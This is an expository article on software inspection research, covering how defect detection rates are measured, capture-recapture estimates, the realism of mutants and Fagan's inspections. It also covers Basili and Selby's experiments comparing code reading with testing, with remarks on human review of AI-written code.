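# What Software Inspection Research Says About Human Review of AI-Written Code and Plans

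## How a detection rate is measured

Software inspection research examines how many mistakes people find when they read a program, or the plans and documents behind it, and what helps them find more. It began in the 1970s, when IBM and other companies made reading programs a formal step in development and started counting the mistakes found. Researchers have since run experiments with students and professional programmers, and companies have kept records of which mistakes their reviewers caught and which turned up later. The figures matter again because AI systems now write a large share of new code, and people have to decide how far to trust human review of it.

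Most of this research relies on the detection rate, which is the number of defects a review finds divided by the number present. The defects found are fairly easy to count. The total is harder to count because it includes defects nobody has noticed, and every method of counting those requires its own assumption. A reviewer who reads the same way each time might score 40 percent under one method and 80 percent under another.

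### Defects, reviews and tests

A computer program is a text, written by programmers in a formal language, that gives a machine instructions to carry out. A specification states what the program has to achieve. A defect is a flaw in the code, or in a document such as the specification or the design, that would make the system behave differently from how it should.

A library program's specification might set a fee for books returned after more than 14 days but exempt children. If the programmer writes "14 days or more", the program charges people who return a book on the last permitted day. If the programmer forgets the exemption for children, the defect is a missing line. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, call the wrong line a fault of commission and the missing line a fault of omission ("fault" is their word for a defect).

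Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A tester who enters a book returned on day 14 will see a fee that shouldn't be there, but one who tries only day 3 and day 30 will miss the error. Reviewing means reading the text. An inspection is a formal review in which participants have assigned roles and keep written records. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, describe the usual sequence, in which each reviewer reads the material alone, the reviewers meet to collect what they found, and the author makes the repairs. Code review is the lighter modern practice in which colleagues read a proposed change and comment on it, usually without a meeting.

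Reviewers also raise false alarms, which are reported problems that turn out not to be defects. For example, a reviewer might object that the library fee has no upper limit when the specification doesn't ask for one. Studies measure false alarms in different ways. Porter and colleagues recorded the share of each reviewer's reports that the meeting judged not to be defects. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test of AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips, measures the share of correct pieces of code that a reviewer rejects. Either figure should be reported with the detection rate, because a reviewer could detect every defect by calling everything defective.

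The top of the fraction, the number of defects found, also depends on which reports are counted. Porter and colleagues excluded reports about coding style and reports of problems that needed no change to the code. Including them would have credited the same reviewers with more finds.

### Where the denominator comes from

A researcher can plant, for example, twenty defects in a program and count how many the reviewers find. The denominator of the detection rate is then exact for the planted defects. The program may also contain defects its author introduced by accident, and planted defects may be easier or harder to spot than those.

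A researcher can also build the answer key from a project's own history. Developers keep a list of the defects they find while building a program, and the researcher puts those defects back and asks new people to find them. Many experiments mix historical and planted defects. Basili and Selby used four programs with 34 faults in total. Two of the programs held 19 faults, all from the original development, and the other two held 15, some made by the original programmers and some planted. Using historical defects is more realistic than planting them all, but the key omits any defect that every developer overlooked. If those defects are harder to find, the measured rate comes out too high.

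Companies mostly use a third method, which is to add the defects that the review found to those that surfaced later, in testing or in use, and treat the sum as the total. If a review finds 30 defects and testing finds 10 more, the detection rate is 75 percent. If the first year of use then turns up another 20, the rate for the same review drops to 50 percent. This rate can only fall as time passes, so it means little unless one knows when the counting stopped.

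*Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) lists inspection detection rates published by companies and researchers, which range from 19 to 93 percent. Much of that spread may be real, since the teams and the material differed, but the denominators differed too. The 19 percent, from a sales and inventory system at Hewlett-Packard, refers only to defects that testing could also have found. The 93 percent, from an IBM project in Britain, refers to all the defects found over the life of the product. Bull, a computer maker, got about 70 percent by counting defects only until the end of system testing, and the often-quoted 82 percent from the insurer Aetna is based on the defects known after six months of use. Some organisations narrow the denominator further, to the defects that the inspection should have caught,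 so someone must judge afterwards where each defect came from.

Porter and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They wrote that nobody ever knows exactly how many defects a piece of software contains, so they looked for a workable substitute. They could always count the defects found per thousand lines of code, but that measure is fair only if all the code starts out with the same density of defects. Tracking the code through testing and customer use would be the most accurate method, but the results would arrive long after the project ended. Even then, some defects might remain hidden, and it can be hard to tell an original mistake from a change that a customer requested later.

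### Estimating the total from planted defects

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate the total without waiting. He borrowed it from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by adding some marked fish and checking what proportion of the next catch is marked.

Plant S defects in a program. Reviewers who don't know which defects are planted go through it and find s of the planted ones, along with n natural ones. Their detection rate for planted defects is s/S. If they find natural defects at the same rate, then n is that same fraction of the unknown natural total N:

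n / N = s / S, and therefore N = nS / s

If reviewers find 8 of 20 planted defects, their detection rate is 40 percent. If they also find 12 natural defects, the estimated total is 12 × 20 / 8 = 30 natural defects, so they have missed an estimated 18.

This estimate has two weaknesses, and the smaller one is chance. Eight out of twenty is a small sample, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent. Using those limits in the formula instead of 40 percent gives a natural total between about 19 and 63, which leaves between about 7 and 51 defects unfound. Planting more defects would narrow this range. Even this range ignores the chance variation in how many natural defects were found, in this case 12. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) worked out correct limits for Mills's method in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*.

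Planting more defects does not fix the other weakness, the assumption that natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones. Every row below uses the same review results, with 8 of 20 planted defects and 12 natural defects found, but a different assumption about how easy natural defects are to find compared with planted ones.

| Planted defects, compared with natural ones | Detection rate for natural defects | Natural defects in total | Missed |
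|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to find | 40% | 30 | 18 |
| Twice as easy | 20% | 60 | 48 |
| Half as easy | 80% | 15 | 3 |

There is no way to tell from the review itself which row is right. The same objection applies to any experiment that plants defects and reports the share found, even if the researcher never estimates a total, because that share is a detection rate only for the planted defects.

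### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A detection rate can also be measured without planting defects, by comparing what two reviewers find independently. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. In software review, the defects that one reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals.

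Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, a colleague finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The colleague found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 defects, or half. If the colleague also found half of all the defects, the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so they missed an estimated 4.

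When the numbers are small, a difference of one error in the overlap can change the estimate substantially. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a program with 100 errors in which one person finds 20 and another finds 25. An overlap of 5 gives the correct estimate of 100. The nearest possible estimates are 83, from an overlap of 6, and 125, from an overlap of 4.

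Blind spots that the two reviewers share cause a larger error. The calculation works only if a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the conspicuous defects and miss the obscure ones. Imagine a program with 20 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10 percent chance of finding. On average, each reviewer will find 14 defects, and about 7.4 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 14 / 7.4, or roughly 26, when the true total is 40. The reviewers have found about 21 defects between them and would conclude that about 6 remain, when about 19 do. The Air Force report explains that the second reviewer has, in effect, only the easier bugs to draw on, so the method estimates the number of easier bugs.

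The estimate can also be far too high. If one reviewer concentrates on calculations and the other on the user's screen, their lists will hardly overlap, even when together they have found nearly every defect. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture on the Lucent inspections and abandoned it, partly because their inspectors often found completely different sets of defects.

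Statisticians have developed versions that allow for reviewers of unequal skill, defects of unequal difficulty, or both. One of them, the jackknife estimator, uses the number of defects that only one reviewer found. If there are many of these, there are probably many others that no reviewer found. With k reviewers, the simplest form of the estimator adds (k − 1)/k times that number to the total number of defects found. In the example of the 12 and the 10, ten defects were on only one list, so the estimate is 16 + 5 = 21.

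Eick and co-workers, who in 1993 described the first use of capture-recapture in software inspections, had no document with a known number of defects to check their estimates against. They asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so. That is weak support, because inspectors don't know about the defects they all missed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had a known total in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, but their readers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The uncorrected estimates were too low.

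*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) is the most thorough check. It used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which software professionals read requirements documents, which set out what a system must do. The documents described a cash machine, a parking garage and ground software for satellites. Six to eight people separately read each of the eight versions, which had 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more from the readers, applied six estimators to the defects each team had found, and compared the estimates with the known totals.

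The estimates of total defects were generally too low. No estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, where satisfactory meant a typical error within 20 percent and no extreme outliers. For teams of three, the jackknife's median error was 27 percent on the low side, and another estimator once gave fifteen times the true number. A manager wants to know how many defects remain, and an error in the total can produce a much larger percentage error in that number. If three reviewers have found 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 27 percent too low, about 2 defects will seem to remain when there are 10.

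The estimates are more accurate with four or more inspectors. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) put the median error at 5 to 16 percent for models that allow for some defects being easier to find than others, and recommended the jackknife, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, a shorter account of the same work. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues surveyed the first decade of research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked experience of using capture-recapture. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, called the existing estimates "far too unreliable". Padberg's verdict seems fairer for everyday code review, which often has one or two readers.

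A much easier alternative is to ask the reviewers what share of the defects they think they caught. Briand and colleagues mention a study from 2000 in which such guesses had a median error of zero. People guessed too high about as often as too low, so individual guesses could still have been far off.

### Whether planted defects resemble real ones

Briand and colleagues also report an early objection to Mills's method. John Musa and his co-authors, who wrote about software reliability in the 1980s, argued that realistic defects are hard to plant and that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the second row of the table is the realistic one, and experiments with planted defects overstate reviewers' detection rates.

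Most of the evidence collected since then concerns mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as turning "more than 14" into "14 or more", or deleting a line. Researchers like mutants because they are easy to make and reproduce. Another reason, which Just, Jalali and colleagues give in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), is that the full set of real faults in a program is usually unknowable.

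*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults that people had planted by hand. The 38 real faults came from a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. The hand-planted faults were in seven much smaller programs, where ten people had tried to make them as realistic as possible. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and recorded what share of the mutants and what share of the faults each set caught. The sets caught similar shares of mutants and real faults. The hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones, the opposite of what Musa had claimed.

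Both claims can be true. Someone who plants faults in a hurry may produce obvious ones, while someone trying hard to be realistic may produce faults subtler than the average accidental one, so the direction of the bias depends on who plants the faults and how. The comparison is also indirect, because the real and hand-planted faults were in different programs and only the mutants were common to both.

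Later work mostly supports using mutants as stand-ins for real faults. Just and colleagues found that sets of tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, regardless of how much of the code the tests run. However, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues on choosing the order in which to run tests, which concluded that mutants may be a poor stand-in. The question was still open for deep-learning programs, which train neural networks, when *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) examined it.

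All of these studies used tests, however, and their findings may not apply to reviews. A test runs the program, so its outcome doesn't depend on whether the faulty line looks odd, but whether a reader notices the fault may depend heavily on that. A mutant can have the same effect on the program's behaviour as a natural defect and still stand out to a reader because one symbol clashes with the code around it.

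Mahmud's study of AI reviewers is the most direct evidence on this point. For each of 42 chip designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by an AI code generator, and a mutant. Twelve AI models judged each version separately against the specification. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutants, a threefold difference. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both parts of the comparison, 22 and 21 percent of the time, so a greater tendency to reject code when judging mutants can't explain the gap. Mahmud suggests the gap arises because a mutant changes a single visible symbol, while a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right.

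This would make Mills's formula underestimate the number of missed bugs. The reviewers found 495 of the 504 planted defects and 476 natural ones, so the estimated natural total is 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485. That implies they missed 9 natural bugs, but they actually missed 28. These reviewers were AI models and the real bugs were machine-made, so the size of the gap may not carry over to people. But the reason Mahmud gives for the gap would also apply to human readers, including those in experiments that insert bugs into model-written code and ask people to find them.

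Answer keys also contain mistakes. Mahmud began with 120 designs and found that in six of them, the supposedly buggy version was functionally equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of simulator quirks. Those six designs accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers had apparently missed. Before the correction, most of the reviewing models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs from one generator, but all of those misses came from three of the six faulty designs.

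Mutants raise the same problem, because a small change sometimes makes no difference to what a program does. Andrews and colleagues assumed that any mutant their tests missed was harmless, and left it out of the total. They had thousands of tests for most programs, so the assumption may have been reasonable. With fewer tests, it can be badly wrong. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model wrote mutants for short programming exercises, and 65 of them passed an extended set of tests. On inspection, only 9 were harmless, and 49 were serious bugs that showed up only on unusual inputs, such as an empty string. Whether the remaining 7 were bugs depended on how one read an unclear specification.

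## Fagan's inspections and the 82 percent figure

Michael Fagan developed the formal inspection at IBM in the early 1970s. He had come from hardware engineering, where a mistake in a finished chip means scrapping the chip. There he had asked teams of engineers to study designs that had already been tested, and he recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) that they found many defects the tests had missed. After moving to software in 1971, he tried the same approach on programs, varying the number and roles of inspectors and measuring the results. The trials took three and a half years and involved several hundred developers and managers. His 1976 paper on the method is the source of the 82 percent detection rate that later writers often quote.

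### The procedure

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes two main inspections. The first covers a program's design, once it is detailed enough that each design statement will become three to ten instructions of code. The second covers the code itself, after it compiles without errors and before testing starts.

A good-sized inspection team has four members. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The moderator has to be a competent programmer but doesn't need to be an expert on the program being inspected. The designer planned the program, the coder turned the plan into code, and the tester writes or runs the tests. If one person did both the design and the coding, a coder from a similar project takes the coder's role.

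The inspection begins with an overview, in which the designer explains the program to the others. Code inspections usually skip this step because the same people have already inspected the design. Each member then prepares alone by studying the material, a ranking of the types of errors (Fagan's word for defects) found in recent inspections, and a checklist of clues for spotting them. Fagan expected this preparation to help members understand the material but to uncover relatively few errors.

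The team was supposed to find most of the errors in the meeting that followed. One member, the reader, restated the material in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for the method, recommended a reader other than the author, because an author's interpretation can hide an error. For example, the programmer who wrote "14 days or more" in the library program might well read it out as "more than two weeks". When someone spotted an error, the moderator noted its type and severity, and the team moved on without discussing how to fix it.

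The moderator writes a report within a day. In the rework step the author makes the corrections, and in the follow-up the moderator checks that every problem is resolved. If the rework changes more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan found that most teams became less effective after about two hours, so he limited meetings to that length and to two a day. For systems code, such as an operating system, he suggested planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, not counting comments. At that pace, a two-hour meeting covers 300 lines. A thousand lines would take each member 8 hours of preparation and almost 7 hours of meetings, so a team of four would spend about 59 hours before anyone corrected anything.

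### The program at Aetna

The 82 percent figure comes from one program. In June 1975, two programmers at the insurer Aetna Life and Casualty in Connecticut wrote an application of 4,439 statements in COBOL, a language for business software. Three to five people took part in the inspections. Fagan cites an IBM marketing newsletter as his source for the case.

| Stage | Errors found per thousand statements | Share of total |
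|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 82% |
| Unit test and preparation for acceptance test | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 46 | 100% |

In unit testing, programmers run each part of a program separately. An acceptance test checks whether the finished program is fit to hand over. Every known error that the inspections missed turned up before the acceptance test began.

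The table's figures of 38 errors found by inspection and 46 in total are rates per thousand statements. For the whole program, they come to about 169 errors found by inspection out of 204, which left 35 for testing. Briand and colleagues treated the rates as actual error counts. This doesn't change the percentage, but it understates the number of errors by a factor of more than four.

Six months without a reported error is a good result for a program of this size. It doesn't establish that no errors were left, because users only run into an error when they do something that triggers it. A mistake in a calculation that Aetna ran once a year could easily have stayed hidden. If 50 errors remained undiscovered, the inspections found 169 of 254, or about 67 percent. With 134 undiscovered errors, the rate would be 50 percent. There is no sign that the program had that many, but the 82 percent is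 better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

The 82 percent figure is also the combined result of two inspections. Briand and colleagues cite a study by Collofello and Woodfield of a much larger project, with about 700,000 lines of code and more than 400 developers. Design inspections there found 54 percent of defects, and code inspections found 64 percent. If the two worked independently, a design defect that went through both had about an 83 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.46 × 0.36). Defects introduced during coding went through only the second inspection, so the combined rate for the project would have been lower. Still, Aetna could have reached 82 percent without either inspection being exceptional, and that rate is too much to expect from a single reading of the code.

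The Aetna team didn't read at the pace Fagan suggested for systems code, either. They prepared for the code inspection at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in the meeting. For the design, the rates were 898 and 652. Fagan called this four to six times faster than systems programming, but the team's rates were between 3.6 times (code meeting) and 9 times (design preparation) the ones he suggested. The case therefore isn't evidence that reading 125 to 150 lines an hour finds 82 percent of defects.

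Business software may have been easier to read than an operating system. Or the team might have caught some of the other 35 errors by slowing down, which would fit a later IBM study. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) reports that slower inspections found more errors in that study.

### Fagan's other figures

Fagan didn't present 82 percent as a general rate. He warned that his operating-system results depended on many factors and "cannot be considered representative of every situation". That warning seems to apply even more to the 82 percent figure, which came from one small program written by two people.

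His paper also reports a lower figure from a systems project, where design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. Fagan pointed out that the rate for each inspection must have been lower than that. The count ended before customers used the software. To show how managers could use inspection data, he assumed that an inspection finds 50 percent of errors, so a team that had found 10 errors in a module could expect 10 more.

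The main experiment in the paper compared part of an operating system that had gone through inspections with a similar component whose developers had used walk-throughs, a less formal kind of group review. During equivalent testing, the inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines. The experiment didn't measure a detection rate. It included only one component of each kind, and the comparison is fair only if the two started out about equally defective.

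Fagan's 1986 follow-up reported results from several companies. One was the 93 percent detection rate from IBM in Britain, where, according to Briand and colleagues, seven programmers had written 6,271 lines. Briand and colleagues also report rates of only "over 50%" from Standard Bank of South Africa and American Express, where the moderators had no training. Porter and colleagues cite another claim about the Standard Bank project, that inspections cut the cost of corrective maintenance by 95 percent. The 95 percent is a saving relative to some expected cost, but it is easy to mistake for a detection rate when it appears next to the 82 and 93 percent figures.

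An appendix to IBM's manual shows how much a detection rate in the nineties can depend on which errors are counted. It describes an internal project of about 6,250 statements, which is close in size to the British project but may be a different one. Design and code inspections found 136 major errors, unit testing found 41 more, and system testing found 11. No others appeared in the first six months of use. The inspections therefore found 72 percent of the 188 known errors. Leaving out the 41 from unit testing raises the rate to 93 percent.

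When the project team calculated how much the inspections had saved, it assumed that six errors would eventually surface in use despite the clean six months, which would make the rate 70 percent. The manual also gives separate figures for the code inspections. They found 94 major errors and testing then found 52 more, so the code inspections caught about 64 percent of the known errors that reached them. That is the same rate as on Collofello and Woodfield's far larger project, and it is a more useful comparison for code review than the 82 percent figure.

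By 2002 Fagan ran a company that sold training in inspections. He wrote that many organisations had "comparatively modest to poor results" because they had carried out only part of the process. He may have been right about some of them, and the lower rates from projects without trained moderators would fit his explanation. But if people decide whether an inspection was done properly after seeing what it found, no disappointing result can count against the method. To test the explanation, someone would need to check how closely each team followed the procedure without knowing the team's detection rate.

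### The savings that companies reported

Porter and colleagues agreed that inspections find defects. But they reviewed two decades of studies and concluded that the benefits were often overstated and the costs understated, mainly because the reported savings relied on guesses about what would have happened without inspections.

At Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, inspectors found about one defect per hour of work. A defect reported by a customer took an average of 4.5 days to repair, and the published conclusion was that each hour of inspection saved about 33 hours of maintenance. The calculation treats every defect found in an inspection as one that would otherwise have reached a customer, but testing would have caught some of them first, with less work.

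Other studies assumed that each defect found in inspection saves the average time it takes to find one in testing. On that assumption, if testing takes 10 hours per defect, finding 40 defects in inspection saves 400 hours. But in the experience of Porter and colleagues, testers ran the same tests whether or not anyone had inspected the code, and the time they spent depended more on their resources and on how reliable the product had to be.

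The sales and inventory project at Hewlett-Packard shows how sensitive the result can be. Inspections took 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects. The company estimated that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find in system testing and each noncritical one 6 hours of maintenance, so the net saving was

12 × 20 + 78 × 6 − 90 = 618 hours.

But earlier testing on the same project had found and fixed 51 defects in 310 hours, or about 6 hours each. If that testing had also found the 12 critical defects, the saving would fall to 450 hours, most of it from the noncritical defects. The critical defects alone would have saved 72 hours, less than the 90 hours the inspections took. Some of those 90 hours were spent on noncritical defects, though, so an inspection aimed only at critical ones might have been quicker.

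Porter and colleagues also argued that companies overlooked the delays that inspections caused. A typical release of the software for a large AT&T telephone switch needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants whose schedules had to match. The researchers estimated that these delays added ten weeks to one release's development time of 60 weeks. They doubted whether data from the 1970s still applied, since computers had become fast enough to make extensive testing practical and tools could find some defects automatically. Fagan later left mechanical defects to tools and so dropped the checklists.

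Most of these objections concern money, and a detection rate could be accurate even if the savings calculated from it were wrong. But one also affects the rate itself. In a set of more than 100 industrial inspections, 60 percent of the issues recorded at meetings had no effect on how the software ran. If a company counts such issues as defects, its detection rate will look high, because testing could never have found most of the defects credited to inspection.

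### Wagner's survey

Companies with good results are also more likely to publish them. Briand and colleagues acknowledged this when they took 57 percent as the most likely rate for code inspections, based mainly on company reports. Wagner (2006) used a wider range of evidence in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*. The survey's 68 papers included experiments with students and analyses of finished projects, and the average rate for inspections was much lower.

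| Share of defects found | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 8.5% | 30% | 34% | 92.7% |
| Testing | 7.2% | 47% | 50% | 89% |

The Aetna result is near the top of the range for inspections. But Wagner used "inspection" for any reading of a document to find defects, so the 30 percent median isn't a typical rate for inspections like Fagan's. A student reading alone could count as much as a trained team with a moderator, and a requirements review could count as much as a code review.

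Wagner also gave every result equal weight, whether it came from a single experiment or was itself an average. Suppose one study finds 16 of 20 defects and another finds 300 of 1,000. The unweighted mean is 55 percent, although the reviewers found only 31 percent of the defects overall. Wagner did this because many papers didn't report their sample sizes, and leaving them out would have discarded scarce data. The survey was meant to supply rough averages for a model of quality assurance costs, and Wagner conceded that it could be criticised for combining such different sources.

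The studies used different denominators, so even a weighted average of their results would have no single meaning. The wide range is probably the more reliable finding. It shows that the label "inspection" is a poor guide to how many defects a review will catch.

The gap between inspections and testing is also hard to interpret. Wagner concluded that defects were harder to find by inspection, but the two averages come from different collections of studies, with different programs and defects. Inspections did better on Collofello and Woodfield's project, with 64 percent for code inspections and 38 percent for testing, but that comparison is unfair to testing, which came later and had to find the defects the inspectors had missed. To compare the methods directly, researchers have to give readers and testers the same programs, containing the same defects.

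## Code reading compared with testing at Maryland and NASA

Basili and Selby compared code reading with testing three times between 1982 and 1984, with 74 people in all. The first two groups, of 29 and 13 people, were advanced students at the University of Maryland with less than two years of work experience on average. The third group was 32 professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and Computer Sciences Corporation who developed ground software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience.

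The researchers used four small programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 defects in total. One program arranged text into lines, one plotted points on a grid, one managed short lists of numbers, and the longest maintained a database of bibliographic references. The code had no comments, the notes programmers add to explain what the code is for. Basili and Selby called this a worst case for readers.

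Each group worked on three of the programs. Each person read one program, used functional testing on another, and used structural testing on the third. The pairing of method and program varied from person to person, so no method always had the easiest program or the best people. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day, which kept people from passing on what they had found.

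Functional testers received the specification and could run the program, but they didn't see the code. They grouped inputs that the program should treat alike, then chose tests from each group and at the boundaries between groups. A tester of the library program might try loans of 5 and 30 days, then the boundary cases of 14 and 15 days.

Structural testers received the code and wrote tests to run every statement in it at least once. They got the specification only after running the tests, and then compared it with the output they had produced. The readers had the code and the specification but couldn't run anything.

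### Reading by stepwise abstraction

The reading method, called stepwise abstraction, draws on the work of Harlan Mills. The reader works out what each small piece of code does, combines those descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compares that with the specification. Cleanroom, a way of developing software in which programmers don't run their own code, relies on the same kind of reading.

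One of the 34 defects shows how it works. The list program had a routine that was supposed to reverse the order of a list. In simplified notation, it went like this:

```
first = 1
last = length of the list
while first <= last:
    list[first] = list[last]
    last = last - 1
    first = first + 1
```

The reader starts with the three lines inside the loop, which copy the item at position "last" into position "first" and then move both positions one step towards the middle. The reader then considers the whole loop, which repeats these steps until the two positions meet or cross. Overall, the loop overwrites the first half of the list with a mirror image of the second half and leaves the second half unchanged.

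So the routine turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 3, 3, 4, but the specification requires the reverse order, 4, 3, 2, 1. This is a defect of omission because the programmer forgot to save each item before overwriting it and then put the saved item at the other end.

Someone who skims the routine knowing it's meant to reverse a list will see two positions moving inwards and may well assume it works. Stepwise abstraction makes the reader state what the code does before deciding whether that is right. A tester would catch this defect with almost any list of two or more different numbers, but not with a list of one.

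### How much the readers and testers found

Across all three groups, code readers found an average of 54 percent of a program's defects, functional testers 55 percent and structural testers 41 percent. But the professionals and the students had quite different results.

The professionals found 16 percentage points more of the defects by reading code than by testing it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 22 points. They found 11 points more with functional testing than with structural testing. Their average across all methods was 50 percent, so these differences imply that they found about 60 percent of the defects by reading, 50 percent by functional testing and 39 percent by structural testing.

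The professionals also found defects faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. Finding a defect by reading also shows which lines are wrong, while a tester who sees bad output still has to find the cause. NASA's report on the experiment, *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), concluded that reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost.

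The students' results don't support such a general conclusion. In the 1982 group, readers and functional testers did about equally well, and structural testers were 13 points behind. The 1983 group showed no significant differences. Its readers had the lowest average, at 3.0 defects per program compared with 3.1 for structural testers and 3.8 for functional testers, but with only 13 students this could easily be chance. The students also didn't find significantly more defects per hour by reading than by testing.

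The number of defects people found depended more on the program than on the method. The professionals found 75 percent of the defects in the list program, 47 percent in the text program and only 28 percent in the database program. The 1983 students also found 28 percent of the defects in the database program, so the professionals' extra experience didn't seem to help them there. The most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, found 5.0 defects per program, compared with 4.2 and 3.9 for the two less experienced groups. But across all 74 people, the correlation between years of experience and defects found was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

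Basili and Selby didn't measure false alarms. The professionals may have found more defects by reading partly because they reported more suspected defects, including some that weren't real.

### Which defects each method found

Basili and Selby classified the defects by the kind of mistake. An interface defect is a wrong assumption about something outside the code that contains the defect. For example, the routine that checked whether a list was empty returned true for a list with one item. It was written as if the list's end marker were one place past the last item, but the routines that added items put the marker on the last item.

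A control defect sends the program down the wrong path, as "14 days or more" does in the library program. A computation defect produces a wrong value, and a data defect misuses a data structure, for example by never checking whether an index is full. The table shows the average share of each type that people found. It leaves out three defects of other types, and its last two rows classify all 34 defects another way.

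| Type of defect (number) | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (13) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation (8) | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control (7) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data (3) | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Omission (10) | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Commission (24) | 54% | 54% | 44% |

Readers did best on interface defects. Basili and Selby thought this was because stepwise abstraction makes people combine what different routines do, which exposes mismatches between them. Functional testers did best on control defects, many of which involve the kinds of conditions that boundary tests check. No method found many data defects, and the differences between methods weren't significant.

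Structural testing was weak on omissions, and 44 percent of the people using it found none. This is probably because a tester who aims to run every line has no reason to try the case that a missing line should have handled. The two kinds of testers executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and the percentage they executed had no correlation with the number of defects they found.

The mix of defects may also explain part of the gap between the professionals and the students. Interface defects, which reading finds better than testing does, made up 13 of the 28 defects in the professionals' programs, 8 of 22 for the 1982 students and 7 of 27 for the 1983 students. Reading did best relative to testing among the professionals and worst among the 1983 students. Three groups are too few to show that the mix of defects was the cause, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to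 professional skill.

### Defects that testers exposed but didn't report

A tester has to choose an input that makes the program go wrong and then notice that the output is wrong. Basili and Selby measured these steps separately for the 1982 students and the professionals. Their system recorded every input without the testers' knowledge, so they could work out which defects had affected the output on a tester's screen.

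On average, the tests exposed 68 percent of a program's defects, and the testers reported only 70 percent of those. The testers therefore reported about 48 percent of all defects, which is also the average detection rate for the two kinds of testing. Out of every 100 defects, the tests failed to expose 32, and the testers overlooked another 20 that were visible in their results.

One of these was a spelling mistake in the text program, which printed the message "word to long". About three quarters of the people who tested that program had the message in their output but didn't report it. Some may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to mention. But testers also exposed but didn't report about a fifth of the control defects and a similar share of the interface defects.

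Among the professionals, functional and structural tests exposed similar shares of the defects, but functional testers reported more of the defects their tests exposed. Structural testers had chosen their tests before seeing the specification, so they may have had less idea of what the output should be.

Programmers today often write the expected result into a test, and the computer compares it with the actual result. That should prevent most of this loss if the expected result is right. The 70 percent figure is a good reason not to trust the impression that a program worked when someone has only run it and looked at what happened.

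### How well people judged their own success

After each session, the professionals guessed what share of the program's defects they had found. On average, they guessed 75 percent but had found 50 percent. The reviewers in the 2000 study that Briand and colleagues mention guessed more accurately, with a median error of zero.

Readers were the best judges of how well they had done relative to one another. The correlation between guesses and actual results was 0.79 for reading and 0.57 for structural testing. Functional testers' guesses did not correlate significantly with their results.

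A likely reason is that functional testers never saw the code. They knew which of their tests had failed but couldn't tell how much of the program they hadn't tried. Readers had read all of the code and probably remembered which parts they hadn't understood. However, some of the correlation may reflect the large differences between programs. A reader who realised that the database program was hard and the list program easy would have made fairly good guesses without knowing anything about the defects they had missed.

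A high correlation doesn't make the guesses accurate, because it could be perfect even if every reader guessed 25 points too high. A manager could reasonably use readers' confidence to decide which code needs a second look, but not to estimate the detection rate.

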